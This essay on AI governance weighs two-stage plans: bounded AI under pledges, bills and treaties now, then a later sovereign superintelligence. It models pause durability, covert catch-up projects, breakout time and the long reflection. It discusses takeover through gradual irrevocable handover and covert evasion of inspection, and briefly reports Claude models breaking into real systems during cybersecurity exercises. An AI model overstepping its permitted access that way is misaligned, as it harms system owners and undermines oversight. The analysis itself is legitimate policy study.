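That is roughly a two-stage plan, with bounded AI now and the larger question left open. But the constitution provides no test of when trust is high enough and no procedure for the later decision. It may also be hard to tell when wider autonomy has become irrevocable power. Suppose AI systems gradually take over a country's power grid, its banks and most of its software. People could reverse each change when they made it, but after twenty years they might be unable to run the country without AI. That would be a handover, in which AI systems receive authority that humans can no longer take back, even though nobody had decided on one.

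OpenAI seems to treat human control as lasting. In October 2026 it reorganised its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, around five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation. Under the spec, models should serve what people value, within firm boundaries set by OpenAI and under human oversight, and should normally treat instructions as the clearest sign of what people value. This is similar to Herd's instruction-following AI and has the same weakness, since much depends on who gives the instructions.

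OpenAI's leaders were more explicit a month later. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman write that keeping people in control is a reason both to continue building AI and to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they want AI companies to agree on such limits, with safeguards in place before each increase in capability.

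This resembles a capability ceiling, but the limits are meant to rise over time, and a company may pass each threshold once it has demonstrated sufficient safeguards. Downes (2026), in a commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, calls it a fancy way of saying there are no limits. The criticism seems fair until someone sets a numerical limit and names a body to enforce it.

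Downes notes that OpenAI refers to perplexity as a standard for measuring progress. Perplexity measures how uncertain a language model is about the next word of a text. A model with a perplexity of 10 is, on average, about as unsure as someone choosing among ten equally likely words. Perplexity is easy to compute and hard to dispute, but a ceiling based on it alone would miss some gains in capability, because a company can train a model to be much better at hacking without making it any better at predicting ordinary text.

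Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, from September 2026, is the strictest of these documents about staying within limits. It puts human control before capability, autonomy and finishing a task. Models must accept shutdown, and must fail at a task rather than get around a rule. The Claude models that broke into real systems during cybersecurity exercises lacked this disposition. Like OpenAI, Microsoft presents human control as something to keep, and describes no later move to a sovereign superintelligence. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, but planned for a revised version to guide development from 2027.

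Each company can rewrite its own rules whenever it likes, and its models may not follow them. Anthropic trains Claude on its constitution, but the 2026 incidents still happened.

### Pledges and bills in the United States

On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an accord on what his administration calls "Super Intelligence" with SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Trump called it morally binding (webindia123, 2026, *Trump signs "morally binding" agreement on Super Intelligence with tech czars*). Basu (2026) summarises the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

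The accord originally had no deadlines, but the White House published some in December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). By 31 December each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it should have minimum internal standards for those controls, and should aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

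The dates make a broken promise easier to notice. But Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing, and the companies hire the auditors themselves. Microsoft and Amazon have not signed, nor has any Chinese developer. The pledges also do not limit how capable a model may become.

Some US law already binds developers. California's SB 53, for example, requires them to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, though it doesn't limit capabilities either. The three proposals in Congress would go further. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, explain that all of them would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. They differ mainly in how much they require:

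- Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least demanding, with no binding federal safety standards. The original version, which Republican Jay Obernolte introduced in July, was meant to avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Obernolte has not formally joined the revised bill.
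- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a licence before a company could release an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside companies to test models before the companies use them, even internally. Developers would be liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties.

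The SAFE AI Act is the measure most relevant to a two-stage plan. Under it, CAISI, a federal AI centre, could require companies to keep within "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and to maintain a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues say this would let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. However, capabilities could keep rising under a limit on growth. If capability could be measured on a single scale, a company allowed to raise it by 10% a month could have models about three times as capable after a year. To create a stable period, CAISI would have to set the permitted growth at or near zero and keep it there.

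Timing is the bill's biggest weakness. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt development almost immediately, but most other measures would start only after 18 months. Even if the bill became law in January 2027, those measures would not start until mid-2028. If it has not passed when the new Congress takes office that January, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

Anthropic's own lobbying makes its position harder to determine. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) judges a draft bill that the company was circulating to lawmakers in October to be much weaker than the original FRONTIER Act. He thinks it might make blocking a dangerous model legally harder than it is today. Amodei's November essay asks for much more. In passages quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei wants federal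 law mainly to set minimum standards that states can exceed in most areas. He also wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even when they comply with AI regulations. The version Anthropic lobbies for in 2027 will be better evidence of its intentions than either document.

### Declarations between countries

Many people who build these systems think company pledges are not enough. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development, though they did not ask for a slowdown itself. They wrote that the world lacks such tools and that no company or country wants to slow down alone.

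Governments have made modest progress. According to Amodei, the White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline could keep an accident from becoming a crisis, and regular contact might build some trust, but neither country gives up anything by having one.

In November, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and said they would share alerts about serious incidents, but they set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The US and China, the two governments that a stabilising agreement would need most, did not sign, and neither did Google or Meta.

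Britain's proposed Manchester Compact could cover the US and China, since both belong to the G20. On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham said that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek an agreement on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. But the G20 works by consensus and its declarations have no legal force, so the compact may end up as vague as the Paris Call. Burnham also wants nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, which, taken literally, would permanently rule out a sovereign superintelligence.

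| Measure | Can anyone enforce it? | Does it cover rivals? | What ends it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's training delay | No | No | Anthropic's decision to start, in January at the earliest |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | No | No | The passing of 14 days, or Anthropic's decision to drop the experiment |
| OpenAI's limits on superintelligence | No, they are only a proposal | Only if other companies agree | Each limit gives way once a company demonstrates sufficient safeguards |
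| White House accord | No | Six US companies | Unclear, and the published deadlines stop at 31 January 2027 |
| The three proposals in Congress | Yes, if they become law | Other US developers, but not projects in China | The regulator could lift a block on a model, but nobody has set a condition for ending the whole regime |
| Paris Call | No | Ten companies and six countries | It contains no limit that could end |
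| Manchester Compact | Probably not | Possibly, through the G20 | Nothing, if human control is to last forever |

Any agreement with a real ceiling would also need reliable records of who owns the chips. In early December, members of Congress questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about reports that Nvidia chips had reached China through a company called Megaspeed. According to Hashim and colleagues, Senator Elizabeth Warren challenged his earlier statement that he had "counted every one" of the chips Nvidia shipped to Megaspeed. Disputes like this would make Plan A's chip count slower and less certain.

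Mowshowitz reports that Amodei supports the Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security bills as ways to restrain China. Better tracking of exported chips could later help inspectors verify a deal. But export controls are meant to keep China behind, and if Salib is right, China won't sign a deal that keeps it permanently in second place.

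## Setting the length of the stable period

Existing plans for a pause agreed by governments range from about ten years to no fixed term. A longer pause gives researchers more time to make a sovereign safe, but each extra year is another chance for the pause to fail. The best length depends mainly on how quickly safety research progresses compared with how quickly the risk of failure accumulates.

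### What brings a pause to an end

Arms control is the closest precedent for rival powers promising to hold back a dangerous technology. The lifetimes of six well-known agreements vary widely:

| Agreement | What it limited | In force | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty | Large warships | 1923–1936 | Japan gave notice and left |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | Missile defences | 1972–2002 | The US withdrew |
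| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty | Medium-range missiles | 1988–2019 | The US withdrew, accusing Russia of cheating |
| New START | Long-range nuclear weapons | 2011–2023 | Russia suspended it |
| Iran nuclear deal | Uranium enrichment in Iran | 2016–2018 | The US withdrew |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | The spread of nuclear weapons | Since 1970 | Still in force, though North Korea announced its exit in 2003 |

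The six treaties were in force for a combined total of about 144 years and five of them failed, a failure rate of roughly 3.5% a year. A pause that failed at this rate would have a 70% chance of lasting ten years and about an even chance of lasting 20. Six famous treaties are a poor sample, so the true annual rate could easily be half or double this estimate.

Limits on weapons can outlast any single treaty. The Congressional Research Service's *Arms Control and Nonproliferation* traces US-Soviet limits on strategic offensive weapons back to the early 1970s, and the two sides kept negotiating new agreements for decades. An AI pause might also survive through successive agreements, but a gap between them would be much more dangerous than a gap in arms control. A country needs years to build a large nuclear arsenal, whereas in Plan A's default forecast, quoted in *A short summary of AI 2040*,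 superintelligence arrives only two months after AI that outperforms top experts.

A pause also ends when someone outside it catches up. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft agreement by MIRI researchers (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), estimates that a US pause would last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. If China joined but nobody enforced the rules elsewhere, the next competitor would probably need a couple of years to catch up. Only a global agreement could plausibly last for decades.

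Even a global agreement would have to account for improving technology. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., December 2025) estimated that the computing power needed for a given level of AI capability falls about sixfold each year. After three years at that pace, a training run at MIRI's limit of 10^24 operations would achieve as much as one with 216 times the computing power today, or about ten times what outsiders estimate OpenAI used for GPT-4. To keep the permitted capability constant, governments would have to lower the limit to less than 5 × 10^21 operations, which is below the level at which monitoring would start under the draft. Cheaper chips add to the problem because more people can afford the computing power still needed.

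Other dangers build up while superintelligence is delayed. On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander lists nuclear war, engineered pandemics and worsening politics among the dangers that advanced AI could help reduce. He worries much less about these than about AI over the next five years. But if alignment research keeps reducing the risk from AI, the other risks will eventually be larger, and further delay will do more harm than good. He expects this to take decades rather than centuries.

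### How long a covert project would need

A covert project could use better algorithms to make up for a shortage of chips. Suppose it has a share *f* of the computing power initially needed for dangerous AI, and algorithms become *g* times more efficient each year. After *t* years, its hardware is equivalent to *f* × *g*^*t* of the original requirement. It has enough when this reaches 1, which takes ln(1/*f*)/ln(*g*) years.

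Alexander says inspectors under Plan A could trace 98.5% of existing chips, so a cheating government might keep 1.5%. The table applies the formula to shares of 1.5% and 0.25%.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Time to catch up with 1.5% | Time to catch up with 0.25% |
|---|---|---|
| Sixfold | 2.3 years | 3.3 years |
| Threefold | 3.8 years | 5.5 years |
| Twofold | 6.1 years | 8.6 years |
| 1.5-fold | 10.4 years | 14.8 years |

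Slowing research helps far more than finding hidden chips. If algorithms improve sixfold a year, finding half of a project's hidden chips delays it by less than five months. A reader of the AI Futures Project's launch post would therefore heavily restrict the supply of chips, which would slow research everywhere by leaving less computing power for experiments. He thinks this alone would gain 15 to 30 years in many scenarios.

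Some of the formula's many omissions make it too optimistic. It sets the amount needed for dangerous AI at all the world's chips, though one training run might need only a tenth of them. In that case the hidden 1.5% is 15% of what the project needs, and the project catches up in about one year with sixfold annual gains or 4.7 years with 1.5-fold annual gains. The formula also ignores any chips the project smuggles in later.

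Other omissions make it too pessimistic. Hidden chips wear out, and a secret team won't learn of every improvement. If the team depended entirely on leaks, Plan A's leakage guesses imply that it would get 67% of sixfold growth (on a logarithmic scale) under full publication and need 3.5 years, or get 14% with sealed sites and need about 17 years. Somebody might also discover the project. If the chance of discovery is 10% a year, a 10.4-year project gets caught about two-thirds of the time, compared with 22% for a 2.3-year project.

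Plan A estimates that a covert project would need more than a decade to reach superintelligence, which baffled one reader of the launch post. As this reader understood the story's covert branch, the hidden project gets there in about 2044, whereas an open race would get there in 2031, roughly a year after the pause begins. The authors replied that the project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, compared with 200 million worldwide at the start of 2029. That is 0.25%, and by the formula a wait of 14 years implies that efficiency grows only about 1.5-fold a year. The estimate therefore seems reasonable if the agreement slows algorithmic progress drastically, but much too long if progress continues at its recent pace. The authors also expect lie detectors and better monitoring to make them very confident by 2040 that no such project exists.

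A cheater who reached a fixed threshold would gain less power under Plan A, where everyone else's AI keeps improving until 2035, than under a complete shutdown.

### When more waiting stops helping

A simple model can show how long a pause should last if the only aim is to reach a safe launch. Let *p* be the risk that launching a sovereign ends in catastrophe, and suppose research reduces it at a rate *k* a year. Let *h* be the yearly rate at which the pause fails, and assume every failure is a total loss. The chance of success when launching after *t* years is the chance that the pause has lasted that long, e^(−*ht*), multiplied by the chance that the launch goes well, 1 − *p*.

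Waiting another year reduces the launch risk, *p*, by about *kp*, but it also carries a probability *h* of losing the whole remaining chance of success, 1 − *p*. The best time to launch is when these two effects balance, which happens when *p*/(1 − *p*) = *h*/*k*. With *h* = 1% and *k* = 10%, the risk at launch should be about 9%. If the risk starts at 50%, it takes about 17 years to fall to that level.

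| Yearly failure rate of the pause | Yearly fall in launch risk | Best wait from a 50% risk | Risk at launch | Overall chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10% | 39 years | 1% | 95% |
| 1% | 10% | 17 years | 9% | 77% |
| 3.5% | 10% | 7 years | 26% | 59% |
| 1% | 2% | 20 years | 33% | 54% |
| 1% | 1% | None | 50% | 50% |

The third row uses the failure rate from the six treaties, and even the best launch date leaves a 41% chance of failure. Making the pause as durable as in the second row would raise the chance of success by 18 percentage points. The exact launch year matters much less. In the second row, launching after 10 or 30 years instead of 17 still gives a success rate of 72–74%.

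A broken pause would probably lead to a rushed launch, not the certain disaster the model assumes. If such a launch had a 30% chance of going well, the best wait in the second row would rise from 17 years to about 21. The model also counts a year of peace and good medicine only if it improves the launch, so anyone who thinks the stable world is good in itself should wait longer. This omission matters a lot in the last row, where the model's best choice is to launch immediately at even odds just because research is slow.

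This rule comes from *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021). In it, *h* is the rate of human extinction from other dangers, such as nuclear weapons and bioweapons. If *h* is 0.1% a year and launch risk falls by 10% a year, the rule is to launch once that risk is about 1%.

Binder points out that a government worried about its own survival will use a higher figure than humanity should. If it expects a 1% yearly chance of destruction in a nuclear war, it would launch its AI at any risk below 9%. A new safety technique that cut the risk from 12% to 6% would lead this government to launch immediately, although humanity would do better to wait until the risk fell to 1%. Publishing safety research could therefore increase the danger if nobody controls who launches.

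### Bostrom's argument for a short wait

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, objects that people are already dying while we wait. About 170,000 die every day, or 62 million a year, and a superintelligence might be able to cure disease and reverse ageing. He compares launching one to risky surgery for a fatal illness, where the patient may gain by waiting for a better surgeon but could die first.

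The paper considers only people who are already alive, and ignores what Bostrom calls "arcane" matters, such as whether the world is a simulation. It assumes that people have 40 years left on average, and that a successful launch would cut everyone's yearly risk of death to that of a healthy 20-year-old, for a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the only options were to launch now or never, launching would give people longer lives on average as long as the chance of it killing everyone was below 97%. If success added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33%.

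The choice changes when people can wait for safety research. Bostrom's timing model uses a constant death rate of 1/40 a year before launch and 1/1,400 afterwards. If *r* is the continuous rate at which research reduces the launch risk, the best time to launch is when that risk has fallen to (1/40 − 1/1,400)/(1/40 + *r*). If research cuts the risk by 10% a year, *r* is about 0.105 and the threshold is about 19%. Reaching the threshold from a 50% risk takes 9.4 years. Binder's rule gives almost the same answer if *h* is 2.5%, because in both models people lose their chance of a good future at that rate while they wait.

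Bostrom's best waits are longest when progress is fairly slow. From a starting risk of 50%, the wait is 3.9 years if research halves the risk every year, since the job is soon done. If the risk falls by only 1% a year, his basic model recommends launching immediately, because too many people would die for too little gain. Several adjustments to the 9.4-year case make only a modest difference:

- Valuing future years 3% less for each year of delay increases the wait to 11.3 years, because the centuries that people might gain count for less.
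- If life after the launch is also twice as good, the wait falls to 6.7 years.
- If people also care less about each extra year the longer they live, it rises to 8.4 years, with a 21% risk at launch.

In a more detailed version, safety research speeds up once a system capable of AGI exists, because researchers can study the system itself and use it as an assistant. The best pause at that point is often months or a few years long. Bostrom's summary is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should reach AGI quickly and pause just before full deployment. But the result depends heavily on a schedule that he made up for illustration. In one scenario, the launch risk falls at a yearly rate of 70% for about four months, 25% for the next year and 5% for the five years after that. Many of the recommended pauses last exactly 1.3 or 6.3 years, which is when the assumed rate drops.

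The assumed death rate also overstates how many people would die in the early years of waiting. A constant rate of 2.5% would mean about 200 million deaths in the first year, more than three times the real number. The actual rate is about 0.75% a year, though it would rise as the people now alive grew older. If it averaged 1%, Binder's rule would give the familiar 17 years instead of 9.

Bostrom accepts that better medicine without superintelligence could justify a longer wait. If people became confident that ageing would slow by 90% within five years, he says, it might make sense to wait 50 years before launching. He doubts that medical AI would reduce death rates quickly, because new treatments need clinical trials and take time to reach the whole world. A two-stage plan could have task-limited AI working on medicine throughout the stable period, and progress there would weaken the argument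 for a short wait.

Critics have objected to the values behind the paper more than to its algebra. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström reads the paper as mostly in favour of rushing, and calls this position abhorrent in present circumstances. He is one of the existing people a quick launch is supposed to help. He was 58 when he wrote this, and he fears that the AI race will kill him before he is 65.

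Some readers asked why *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* was so centred on people now alive. Bostrom replied in the comments that he would not argue that this is the correct moral view, or the one he would endorse all things considered. In 2003 he had shown that very long delays can be worthwhile in theory if future generations count and the delay makes extinction less likely. His introduction to the forum version of the paper also warns readers not to fixate on the numbers.

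The paper is therefore best read as an estimate of how much waiting harms people alive today. That harm is real and falls mainly on old, sick and poor people, who have the most to gain from an early launch. If only existing people count, waiting one or two decades seems defensible, but waiting a century does not. If future generations count too, the deaths still matter, but a small reduction in extinction risk can outweigh them.

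### Noticing that research has stalled or the pause is weakening

Nobody will know *h* or *k* in advance, so a launch date chosen at the start would be based on guesses. Bostrom also models a planner who learns from safety tests. The planner begins with seven equally likely levels of risk, from 1% to 99%, and runs a new test whenever research has cut the risk by another fifth. A system with a 30% risk fails each test 30% of the time, so a single pass is weak evidence of safety, but a long run of failures strongly suggests that the risk is high. In one scenario, testing delays the average launch from 3.9 to about 5 years and reduces the average risk from 22.9% to 20.6%. In another, it brings the launch forward by two years at a slightly higher risk. In both scenarios, testing leaves the planner better off, provided the planner acts on the results.

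To detect a stall, planners need a measure of safety that stays comparable from year to year. For example, one team could plant hidden flaws in AI models and another could try to find them. Suppose the auditors miss 40% of the flaws at first, 20% after three years and 19% after seven. The missed share fell by about 21% a year over the first three years, but by little more than 1% a year over the next four. By Binder's rule, a planner who faces a 20% launch risk and a 1% yearly chance that the pause fails needs the risk to fall by at least 4% a year to justify waiting. The missed share is only a rough guide to launch risk, but a decline so far below 4% a year suggests a stall.

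A stall alone does not justify launching. Planners should first check whether the field has run out of ideas or only lacks money and talented people, and whether another approach would do better. They should also be suspicious of sudden improvement, since auditors may just have become familiar with the kinds of flaw the other team tends to plant.

*AI Breakout Time* proposes a measure for the pause based on the Iran deal, which aimed to keep Iran about a year away from having enough uranium for a bomb. Breakout time for AI is how long a cheater would need to reach dangerous capabilities, and it should be long enough that other countries can be confident of catching the cheater well before it gets there. The post argues that the Iran deal collapsed for political reasons that had little to do with its design.

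The covert-project formula gives a rough breakout time. If the number of hidden chips stays the same and algorithms keep improving at a steady pace, the breakout time shrinks by one year every year. Inspectors could publish a new estimate annually and compare it with the time they take to find test sites that a friendly government has hidden on purpose. If detection takes 18 months and breakout time has fallen to two years, the pause is close to failing even if nobody has broken a rule.

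Political signs may come earlier. Governments might delay inspections, leave chip losses unexplained or ask for more military exemptions. Scientists might also suddenly stop publishing. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals no longer carried papers on nuclear fission, and concluded that the US was working on a bomb. Some governments give formal notice before leaving a treaty. In December 1934, two years before the Washington Naval Treaty expired, Japan announced that it would leave. In an AI agreement, a two-year notice period would be useful only if breakout time were longer than two years. Otherwise, a government could finish its project before the notice ran out.

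If research has stalled but the pause is holding, planners can spend years on a new approach. If research is going well but the pause is weakening, they should try to strengthen the pause with more inspections or tighter limits on research before they consider launching early. They should also be wary of who is reporting the weakness, since a government that wants to launch first has a reason to exaggerate it.

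## Using the time to reflect

A sovereign that reliably pursues its goal could still ruin the future if the goal is wrong. Safety research can make a launch more reliable, but people also have to decide what goal the sovereign should have, and a stable period would give them time to do this. The philosopher Toby Ord calls such a period the *long reflection* in *The Precipice* (2020).

### Security first, then reflection

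In Ord's three-phase strategy for humanity, people first reach *existential security*, then carry out the long reflection, and only then try to achieve humanity's full potential, perhaps across many galaxies. *What is existential security*, a forum post that quotes the book at length, describes the first phase as reaching a place where existential risk "is low and stays low". An existential risk is one that threatens to destroy humanity's long-term potential, through extinction, an unrecoverable collapse or a permanent dystopia.

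A low existential risk isn't enough if it stays constant. At 1% per century, humanity would last another 100 centuries on average. If the risk starts at 1% and falls by a tenth each century, Ord calculates that humanity has a better than 90% chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe.

The AI pauses in existing plans would probably fall far short of this. A pause with a 1% chance of failing each year has a 63% chance of failing within a century. For a 90% chance of lasting a thousand years, a pause would need a yearly failure rate of about 0.01%, less than 1/300 of the rate for the six arms control treaties. So a reflection has to be short unless the institutions that protect it become much more reliable.

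The proposed lengths of the reflection vary widely. EA Forum's *Long reflection*, an encyclopedia entry, quotes "centuries (or more)" from Ord, thousands or millions of years from Wei Dai, and perhaps a million years from William MacAskill, a philosopher who has promoted the idea with Ord. The last two figures may not be independent, because Wei Dai thinks the "thousands or millions" came from an interview with MacAskill.

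*The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* (Larks, 2022) quotes MacAskill imagining 10 billion people spending 10,000 years debating what is valuable. MacAskill considers this a tiny delay because humanity may survive for billions of years. Ten thousand years is the same fraction of a billion years as seven hours is of an 80-year life. But this comparison treats humanity as one long-lived person. For most people alive today, launching a sovereign superintelligence in 10,000 years is no better than never launching one.

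His book *What We Owe the Future* (2022) proposes waiting "many centuries" before people spread to other stars. In the meantime he would encourage cultural diversity and fairly free migration, since where people choose to live is some evidence of which societies are better. He would discourage lying and brainwashing, especially by politicians. He would also stop any one culture from becoming strong enough to conquer the rest, possibly by limiting how populous a country can become.

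*For A Deep Reflection* (2026), by the philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog, proposes a much shorter wait. With AI doing much of the thinking, a few years might bring more progress than humans could make in 1,000 years.

| Author | How long | What would wait |
|---|---|---|
| Ord | Ideally thousands of years | Radical steps such as superintelligence and settling the galaxy |
| MacAskill | Many centuries in his book, perhaps a million years in an earlier interview | Settling other stars, and any culture becoming able to conquer the rest |
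| Wei Dai | Probably at least a century, perhaps far longer | Superintelligence and other extremely powerful technologies |
| Bentham's Bulldog | Perhaps a few years | Unplanned settlement of space, but not superintelligence |

The most important difference for a two-stage plan is whether superintelligence comes before or after the reflection. Ord wrote in 2026, in the comments on Wei Dai's *The Long (Self-)Correction*, that he had pictured the reflection coming first, because humanity doesn't have to accept the risk of building superintelligence. He thinks MacAskill had too. Ord would develop narrower and safer tools instead, such as theorem provers. Bentham's Bulldog would have superintelligence help with the reflection, which a capability ceiling would rule out.

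### What the reflection has to produce

The most ambitious result would be an answer to what is valuable. Bentham's Bulldog illustrates the stakes with two theories of population ethics. Totalism adds up everyone's welfare, while a critical-level view adds up how far each person's welfare is above or below a threshold. If the threshold is 2 and a sovereign could create a trillion people with a welfare of 1 each, doing so would be a gain of one trillion under totalism and a loss of one trillion under the critical-level view.

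There may be no such answer to find. One reader of *The Long (Self-)Correction* argued that people construct new values when they face unfamiliar situations, and could legitimately do so in more than one way, rather than discovering complete "true values" they already have. Bentham's Bulldog answers this kind of doubt by arguing that careful thought should improve decisions even if morality isn't objective. That seems right, but it gives no reason to expect everyone who thinks carefully to reach the same conclusions.

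A more modest result would be a procedure for settling disagreements. MacAskill has floated a crude one, in which each of ten billion people receives an equal share of the universe, perhaps a thousand galaxies, and can trade it. This would work well for people who mainly care about their own share, but it would do little for somebody who believes that the digital minds in a neighbour's galaxies are suffering. People could also agree in advance to use CEV as the procedure.

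Wei Dai asks for something more basic, a process that can correct itself, and dislikes the term "long reflection" because it suggests that people mostly need more time to think. *The Long (Self-)Correction* lists flaws that more time might not fix. People have no workable moral theory, are bad at long-range strategy and don't realise how bad they are. They chase status, and flattery or a plausible philosophical argument can easily lead them astray. Wei Dai's main hope is that humans have somehow made progress on these problems over a very long time, and might continue to do so if nobody gains the power to derail that progress permanently.

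Ord replied that he sees the two proposals as parts of the same thing, but he and Wei Dai disagree about the order. Wei Dai doubts that people can be secure while they still have these flaws, because they might settle on bad values or end the process early out of overconfidence. Ord would deal with the current emergencies first. He expects most traps to develop slowly enough for people to notice and avoid them. Many bad ideas in the past did develop that slowly, but this is less reassuring if billions of people take advice from a few AI systems, since an error could then spread within months.

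A process that corrects itself justifies continuing to wait, but not launching a sovereign, because the launch may end people's ability to correct anything. Before launching one, they would need either an answer they trust or a procedure they are willing to let a machine carry out without them.

It is also unclear how anyone would know when the process had gone far enough. One reader asked Wei Dai how people would know when humans had become safe, suspected the answer was "never", and called that a non-starter.

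### Wei Dai's argument from philosophical difficulty

Wei Dai had argued for years that philosophy makes AI safety harder than it looks. *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty* (2019) starts from the claim that a good long-term future depends on many philosophical questions that people find hard to answer. It lists five ways this could still go well:

- People solve the important problems first and program the answers into an AI.
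- People come to understand philosophical reasoning as well as they understand mathematical reasoning, and build an AI that can do it. Wei Dai calls this solving "metaphilosophy".
- An AI learns philosophical reasoning from humans, or uses simulated humans to do it.
- Everyone agrees to stop technological progress after AI arrives but before people settle space, and humans reflect for thousands or millions of years, perhaps with help from AI.
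- AIs stay under their users' control, enough users care about philosophy to get it right eventually, and ignorance causes no disaster before then.

Wei Dai expects something to go wrong whichever of these options people try, because each has to survive competition, coordination failures and human weakness. A two-stage plan is closest to the long halt, though the halt would have to begin before anyone builds superintelligence. The plan also depends on people using obedient AI systems sensibly in the meantime.

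One reader called the list an argument from lack of imagination. Wei Dai answered that when people have worked on a problem for some time and every approach looks difficult, that is evidence the problem is hard. Another reader asked whether a pretty good future requires so much philosophy. Wei Dai saw a significant chance that it doesn't, but didn't want to rely on luck.

Wei Dai also worries that AI will speed up technology more than philosophy. Companies will probably put more effort into engineering than into ethics, because better engineering can earn them more. Training an AI to do philosophy seems risky when nobody can define good philosophy. AI might not help much with metaphilosophy either, because that is itself a philosophical problem.

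Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, wasn't convinced. He said the relevant question is whether AI would make the gap grow faster than it would have grown anyway. He suggested that because humans are only just capable of philosophy, AI might have more room to improve on them there than in engineering, though he called these intuitions fragile and probably wrong. He also thought that an AI under human control could help solve metaphilosophy, and could hold back any question that might corrupt its overseers' values until they had a theory of how such corruption works.

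If Wei Dai is right, a ceiling on AI may not be enough by itself. An AI well below the ceiling could still help invent weapons or mind-altering technologies faster than people could agree on how to use them. Governments might have to slow some of that work too, or direct much more of the available AI labour towards ethics and institutions.

### Viatopia

MacAskill now prefers a broader aim than one long debate. His *Viatopia* (2026), written for the research organisation Forethought, uses that word for a society that hasn't reached its final form but is "on track for a near-best future", even if nobody yet knows what that future is. The long reflection is one proposal for what a viatopia might look like.

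He contrasts this with utopianism, which picks a final destination. Past utopias often look dystopian today, and he expects ours would look just as bad to wiser descendants. He also contrasts it with solving the most urgent problems one by one. That approach has its merits, but superintelligence would raise many huge problems at once, and people would need some way to prioritize them.

The proposal borrows from the philosopher John Rawls, who described "primary goods", such as health and freedom of thought, that rational people want whatever their other goals. MacAskill suggests that societies have primary goods too, including material wealth, scientific knowledge, a very low risk of catastrophe and the ability to avoid war. A viatopia would also keep many futures possible, encourage people to reflect on their values and help better arguments win over time.

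This gives people something useful to do during a stable period even if philosophers never agree. Governments could measure poverty, the risk of war or the freedom to publish unpopular opinions every year to see whether they were making progress. But the definition is hard to apply, because nobody can tell whether a society is on track for a near-best future without some idea of what makes a future good. MacAskill's list, which he calls provisional, also includes both keeping options open and having enough stability that nobody can easily overturn the arrangements that keep them open. But those arrangements would themselves close off some options.

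### Hanson's objection

In *'Long reflection' is crazy bad idea* (2021), quoted at length in *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, the economist Robin Hanson attacks the whole idea. He argues that many small choices by different people tend to move in the same direction, and within a few decades they can add up to a change that would be extremely hard to reverse. For example, millions of people bought cars and moved to suburbs without anyone deciding that cities should depend on cars. Preventing every change like this for centuries would take far more intrusive control than preventing nuclear war. Hanson thinks it would amount to a world government.

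He also expects such a regime to change what people want. They would get used to a static world of debate, and many would come to see it as ideal. If ending it required a strong consensus, a small group could keep it going forever. With a 95% threshold, for instance, just over 5% of people could block the change.

Ord calls this a straw man. He says neither he nor MacAskill proposed banning all new technology until the reflection ends, and that they would delay only radical steps such as superintelligence or spreading through the galaxy. That answers much of the objection about world government, because a two-stage plan already needs inspectors who can find large AI projects, and interstellar spacecraft would probably be easier to find.

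If ordinary change continues during the reflection, society may drift a long way, and some options will disappear without anyone choosing to give them up. Even narrow controls would need an enforcer that lasts for centuries. Critics quoted in the EA Forum entry add that achieving existential security would itself require large, irreversible decisions of the kind people were supposed to reflect on first.

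The worry about conformity is harder to dismiss. One of Hanson's critics replied that humans lived in fairly static societies for most of history and seem well adapted to them. But that adaptation would make people more likely to accept a permanent regime. The critic's better reply was that destruction by AI or ruthless competition between digital minds would be worse. Hanson himself apparently commented in the same discussion that he would prefer an unrestricted economy of brain emulations to an eternal reflection. So the dispute is partly about values, and more evidence about governments wouldn't settle that part.

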